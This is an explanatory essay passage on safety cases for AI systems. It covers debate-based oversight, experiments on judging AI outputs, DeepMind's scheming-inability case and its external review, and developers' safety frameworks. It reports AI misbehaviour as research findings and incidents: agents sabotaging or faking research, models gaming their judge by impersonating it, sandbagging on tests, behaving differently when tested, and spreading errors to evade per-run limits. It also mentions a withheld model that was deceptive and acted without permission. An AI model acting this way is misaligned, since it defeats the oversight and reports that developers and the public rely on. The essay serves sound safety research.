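### Waiting for the outcome, or limiting the harm

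Some outputs can be checked later. If a model predicts which pumps will fail within six months, the airline can wait six months and see which ones failed. This may give a nearly perfect oracle, but only for the version that made the predictions. If the model retrains every month, the latest results apply to a version six updates old.

Acting on a prediction can also hide whether it was right. If mechanics replace every pump the model flags, nobody learns whether those pumps would have failed unless somebody dismantles and examines them. The airline should therefore choose a random sample of predictions in advance and follow up nearly all of them. If it loses track of 5% of the sample, a cautious assessor has to count those predictions as wrong, and can't claim an error rate below 5% however well the model did on the rest.

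When waiting is too dangerous, engineers can limit the software's effects at run time and claim that it won't cause serious harm, rather than that its outputs are correct. They need evidence that the limits hold for every possible output and that no sequence of permitted outputs can add up to serious harm.

### Dividing a task into parts that people can judge

People may be able to check the parts of an answer when they can't judge the whole. American courts review millions of default judgments a year, which are rulings against people who did not respond to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that checks a case against a fixed list of legal requirements and cites documents for each recommendation. It reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34% compared with unassisted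 work. The largest gains were on requirements that involved long document searches.

The law supplies the list of parts here, and reviewers can check each citation. The engine diagnosis is harder to divide. Mechanics can check whether the fault appears only in wet weather and whether water can reach the connector. But they also have to rule out other explanations for the pattern, which may be as hard as the original question.

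*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems cooperate to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems instead argue against each other for different answers. A person or weaker AI system picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend. To save the judge's time, the debaters can narrow the argument to one disputed sub-question at a time, until the judge has only a small question to decide.

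### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines an assurance case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent deliberately sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and then sends out a paper. The company resets the data centre before the next run.

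The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Nobody can check the second claim by marking the agent's answers. The sketch compares debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and puts each final question to a simulated human judge. This process would take far too much computation to run. A debate follows only one path, but strong debaters should choose the path that matters, much as a single game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better.

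Several assumptions have to hold for this to work. During training, the debaters must not withhold arguments that would win in order to keep those arguments from being reinforced. Buhl and colleagues call evidence of this an "exploration guarantee" and say they don't know how to get a robust one. It must also be impossible to win with an argument whose flaw neither debater could find in a practical amount of time. Buhl and colleagues hope to prevent such wins with a new form of debate, in which one system breaks an answer into claims and the other assigns each a probability. That form requires the conclusion to be stable, meaning small changes in those probabilities don't reverse it. Otherwise the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

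The human judgements must be good enough too. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, wants assumptions about human error that experiments can verify. Wei Dai replied that he couldn't see how to verify the error rate, because many of the questions have no known right answer. This is the same problem as estimating *d*, but for the small questions. Experiments on questions with known answers would help, but someone would still have to argue that people are equally reliable on questions without them.

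Dividing an argument also creates a risk that the parts look sound but the whole is not. A debater might use "reliable" to mean "passed our tests" in one sub-question and "never fails" in another. A judge who sees only one of the sub-questions could approve either without noticing the change in meaning. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the form of debate they chose and hope later forms will let opponents challenge such inconsistencies.

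The third claim addresses the change from training to deployment. The agent may meet new kinds of questions, or may have behaved well only because it was in training. In the sketch, training therefore continues during deployment, with debates about every answer and action and regular model updates. This can correct a growing error rate only after some errors have happened, so the sketch covers only settings where a few errors do little damage.

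The fourth claim requires a limit on errors in each run as well as on average. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an average error rate of 0.1%. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent could keep to the same average over 100 runs by making about 100 errors in one run and none in the others. That is ten times as many as it needs for sabotage. Resetting the data centre makes coordination between runs harder, but Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

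They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes work on such cases more broadly for rarely treating them as tools for managing hazards throughout a system's life. The sketch does include plans for training and checks during deployment, but these can't make up for a missing exploration guarantee.

### Do assisted judges reach the right verdict?

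*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, saw AI systems argue about it, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. A control group instead heard from a single AI adviser, which defended the true statement in some cases and the false one in others.

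| Help given | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but guessing would have been right half the time. The debate group also started with a lower score than the single-adviser group. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people respectively, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could also be chance.

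To test whether rhetoric can mislead judges, Liu and colleagues had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or faulty logic. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so manipulation in ordinary debates may be weaker.

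Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each of the four stories. The two figures therefore also come from different stories, and one pair of stories may have been harder.

Verdicts this unreliable can't support a low pfd. Suppose judges reject a fraction *d* of wrong outputs and a fraction *f* of correct ones. If they reject a fraction *r* of all outputs, then

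q = (r − f) ÷ (d − f)

If the judges are right 60% of the time on both kinds of output, *d* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4. When failures are rare, an error of one percentage point in *f* then changes the estimated pfd by about five percentage points, and running more tests wouldn't remove that error. Even with *d* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.01, testers would have to know *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point to measure a pfd to within about 1 in 1,000. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, panels of seven AI judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

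Debate can help a weaker AI system judge a stronger one's answers in some conditions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. One system proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker system judged. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that balances recognising right and wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but engineers could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

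Those critics were not trained to persuade their judge. Training adds a danger like the one in debugging, because a system rewarded by a judge learns to make the mistakes the judge misses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge gave it higher rewards. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating the judge or a critic.

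With a critic that trained alongside it, the model peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stable accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early trials without a limit it learned to win with long critiques that exploited the judge's bias towards length. They used only mathematics with checkable answers, and expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in other subjects.

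A convincing test of assisted judges would use tasks that the judges can't do alone but whose answers the researchers know. The researchers would train the debaters to win, continuing for much longer than a developer would, measure *d* and *f* throughout, and include kinds of task left out of training. If the judges still noticed at least 90% of failures and rejected almost no correct outputs, engineers could use those figures in an assurance case for similar tasks. For tasks whose answers nobody knows, the engineers would also need some outcomes that become known later, to check that the judges had not become worse.

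## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

The airline uses a general-purpose model to summarise logs, but other customers may use the same model to write software or answer medical questions. A safety case for the model itself raises most of the earlier difficulties at once, because users can ask for anything, many answers are hard to judge, and the developer may replace the model within weeks.

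Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of the most capable ("frontier") models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do this. Interest in such cases has grown since then.

### Claims that depend on the task mix, and claims that don't

Suppose the airline claims that fewer than one log summary in 1,000 contains a serious error. The error rate depends on the task mix, so the airline has to test the model on its own logs. As for a reactor trip system, it needs thousands of tests, with every summary judged free of serious errors, and it has to start again when the developer changes the model. The developer can't make the claim for all its customers, because each has a different task mix.

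Developers' safety policies instead rely heavily on claims meant to hold for any task. One kind, the inability claim, is that the model can't cause a particular harm, whatever anyone asks it to do. If "failure" means causing that harm, every *f* in the sum p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … is zero, so the frequencies *p* don't matter.

A single success would refute an inability claim, so testers have to search for one instead of sampling typical requests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that developers' policies include tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities. Such tests need good tools, good instructions and many attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of attempts, a single attempt will miss the ability 95% of the time, and 50 independent attempts will miss it about 8% of the time. The safety case also needs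 evidence that the model didn't deliberately underperform, and an argument that it couldn't cause the harm without the ability tested.

A safeguard claim is that the model is capable of causing harm, but refusals, filters and monitoring prevent it. Random tests are weak evidence for this too, because some users will look for gaps. Suppose a filter misses one in 100,000 attempts at misuse. It would probably pass 10,000 random tests, but if 100 people each made 10,000 attempts, about ten attempts would succeed, and more if people learned from their failures. Developers therefore need to have skilled testers attack the safeguards, and to show that gaps can be detected and closed quickly. The claim holds only if real attackers are no more persistent or inventive than the testers.

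OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) connects the two kinds of claim through capability thresholds. Before deployment, a system that reaches "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A system that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development. As models improve, developers therefore have to replace inability claims with safeguard claims, which are usually harder to support.

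### When test results don't carry over to use

Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly on every repeated try and every close variant of the question. On roughly one question in nine, the model can give the right answer but doesn't do so reliably.

When each demand arrives only once, the single-try score is the relevant one. But a gap like this is a reason not to treat a kind of task as covered after one correct answer. It would also weaken inability claims, because a model that fails at a dangerous task may succeed on the next attempt or with slightly different wording.

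Some models also show signs of knowing that they are being tested. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, recorded more such signs than before. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves in the rest as it would in real use. The effect is the same as with an oracle that notices only one failure in ten, so tests that would normally support a pfd of 1 in 1,000 support only 1 in 100. If the model might recognise every test, the tests support no bound.

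A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, so testers need to measure whether its behaviour changes, for example by comparing test results with records of similar tasks in real use.

### DeepMind's argument that a model couldn't scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. The case covered the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. Its top-level claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it had such aims. Google DeepMind therefore didn't have to prove that the model's aims were good, which would have been harder.

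The argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and how people are using it, and the ability to act on that knowledge.
2. The model lacked at least one of these abilities.

DeepMind supported the first step partly by comparing the model with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to cause sabotage. For the second step, DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. It expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months.

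Since the model would need both abilities, showing that it lacked either one would be enough. However, the two sets of tests are not fully independent layers of protection, because neither would be reliable if the model deliberately did badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of the case using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. Bloomfield helped devise Assurance 2.0, so the review is not a neutral trial of that method. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing its tests and for being unusually explicit about its argument and some of its weaknesses.

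The reviewers first found that DeepMind's claim was too vague to assess. It covered any severe harm, although the text mostly discussed scheming. It also didn't define "severe", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also didn't specify whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. These details matter because a mistake in the code for Android or Search could affect billions of people.

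The reviewers then challenged the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Two faulty software releases caused such harm without anyone needing exceptional stealth. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

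Only the CrowdStrike incident meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, but one counterexample is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind stated it. A narrower premise, limited to deliberate harm, could still hold, because both incidents were accidents and causing such harm on purpose might take more skill. But DeepMind would have to argue for that premise, and the reviewers found that the promised "threat modelling and examples" amounted to a short comparison with human employees.

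The eleven tests of situational awareness also overlapped. Nine measured whether the model noticed that a configuration file was preventing it from completing a task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. They found two of the five stealth tests informative. They counted another two as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, including one in which models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

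They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the abilities on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real deployment.

The reviewers also wrote three countercases against accepting DeepMind's argument:

- **The tests can't establish inability.** DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and a model might have an ability without using it in a test.
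- **Human oversight may not be strong enough.** DeepMind didn't say who would review the model's work or how quickly they could stop it. Many copies of a model can make the same mistake at once, and produce more work than people can check.
- **Testing the product is not enough.** The case contained no evidence that DeepMind controlled changes between versions, protected the testing software from the model, or had managers who could resist commercial pressure to weaken oversight.

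Another argument in the first countercase is that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around 10⁻⁹, which testing alone can't demonstrate. That figure suits aircraft better than reactors, where engineers combine several systems, each with a much weaker reliability claim. The argument still holds for a less demanding target, because the main doubt was whether the tests measured the right ability, and repeating them wouldn't settle that.

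None of this showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers didn't claim it was. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to approve deployment or meant it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the standards for approval. If it was research, the missing paperwork matters much less, but the unsupported premise about oversight is still a flaw in the argument.

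### What the reviewers recommended

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to state which decision a safety case supports, which version of the system it covers, who will use that version and how they will oversee it. Developers should also provide a hazard log, numerical limits on risk, an explanation of how each test supports each safety requirement, and an estimate of the remaining risk. They should name the changes that would invalidate the case, such as new tools or an updated model.

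Trusted reviewers should be able to inspect logs and, where possible, run their own tests. The developer can restrict access to confidential evidence but should acknowledge that it exists. Reviewers should analyze what could go wrong before reading the developer's analysis, so that they don't just adopt its assumptions. The reviewers also want the company, not individual employees, to be the author of the case, which makes criticism less personal.

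The request for numbers may be the hardest to meet. The reviewers themselves declined to publish numerical estimates of how strongly the tests supported the claims, because the necessary judgements were too subjective. A developer estimating the remaining risk would face the same difficulty.

Speed is another obstacle. The review took about four person-months and covered one round of criticism. In autumn 2026, OpenAI had a candidate successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after releasing it. With a modular case, reviewers could keep the parts about hazards and human oversight and re-examine only the evidence about the new model. But the contract between the modules would have to state which abilities the oversight can handle, and a new model might have abilities beyond those.

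### *Clear, Compelling Arguments*

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, criticises AI safety cases more generally. Feakins and colleagues argue that the success of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, which advocates of AI safety cases often cite, is a reason to copy the method only if the practices behind that success are adopted too.

Most proposed safety cases for AI models focus on the decision to deploy and rely on the absence of dangerous behaviour in tests. A safety case for an aircraft engine also uses tests, such as simulated bird strikes, but it depends on design decisions made years earlier as well. For an AI model, the equivalent evidence would include why the developer chose the training data and methods, and what it did to make the model easier to monitor.

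Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. This is a good reason to require contracts between modules, but not to reject modules altogether, since avionics cases show that separation can work. If a pretraining case assumes that later training will remove a dangerous ability, the later case has to show that it did.

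Their alternative starts with hazards and follows them through the model's life. For example, a model may learn facts useful for making weapons because developers can't remove all of them from the training data. The developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add further safeguards because that training is imperfect. They record the remaining risk, and a named person or organisation decides whether to accept it.

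This gives a fuller account of what developers did, but doesn't show how much risk remains. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To apply that test, companies need some idea of how likely the harm is, and Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods would be hard to apply to frontier models. They also note that if the possible harm is human extinction, its severity seems infinite, so even a tiny probability would dominate the calculation.

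The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had already made a different objection in 2025. He thought safety cases had bad "epistemic effects" and argued that companies should publish risk reports instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to "paper safety", in which a case is written just to rubber-stamp a decision. This is only a partial answer, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe may favour supporting evidence at every stage. They still need someone to argue the other side.

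### What developers do now

Twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI has since come closest to calling its own documents safety cases. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. By August, OpenAI was delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

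OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would provide some of the early evidence that Feakins and colleagues want. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new capabilities bring new complexity.

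The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they also advise developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further work. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, would give approval after staff had written down their objections.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During training, when alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (isolated computing environments). As models gain wider access, it relies more on alignment and controls in the surrounding system.

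OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor it had ready within a month. The model was more deceptive about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead without permission, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The decision is evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would withhold a model customers wanted, because these faults also made the product worse.

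Anthropic's approach is closer to Greenblatt's proposal. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as described in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls for risk reports every three to six months and for work towards comprehensive external review. Mowshowitz regards the policy as a plan rather than a binding commitment. According to his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of one Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that DeepMind's internal safety councils approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.

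OpenAI's leaders want all companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Perplexity also doesn't show which harmful tasks a model can do. It might help decide when a company needs a new safety case, but it would be poor evidence within one.

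### Whether developers have earned the name

One can support safety cases for AI without claiming that current ones are good. DeepMind stated its argument clearly enough that six outsiders with little access to the company found an unsupported premise. A table of test scores would have given them much less to challenge. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues attribute the gaps to the state of the field as well as to DeepMind. Feakins and colleagues also think that established methods can help.

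Calling a document a safety case risks making readers trust it as much as they would trust one for a nuclear reactor. Reactor engineers have decades of records from similar plants, and an independent regulator can refuse permission to operate. An AI company that writes and approves its own case has no such records or regulator. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would produce a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He worries in particular about relying on a list of known risks.

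David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier launches before he resigned, also wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. He argues that current tests can't guarantee safe behaviour after deployment, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. OpenAI said in response that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary, as quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

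Developers could earn more trust by letting outsiders compare their safety cases with what happens after release. Before each release, a company could publish how many incidents of each severity it expected, and then report the actual number. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to bypass safeguards and evade monitoring, so there would be plenty to count, at least of the milder kinds.
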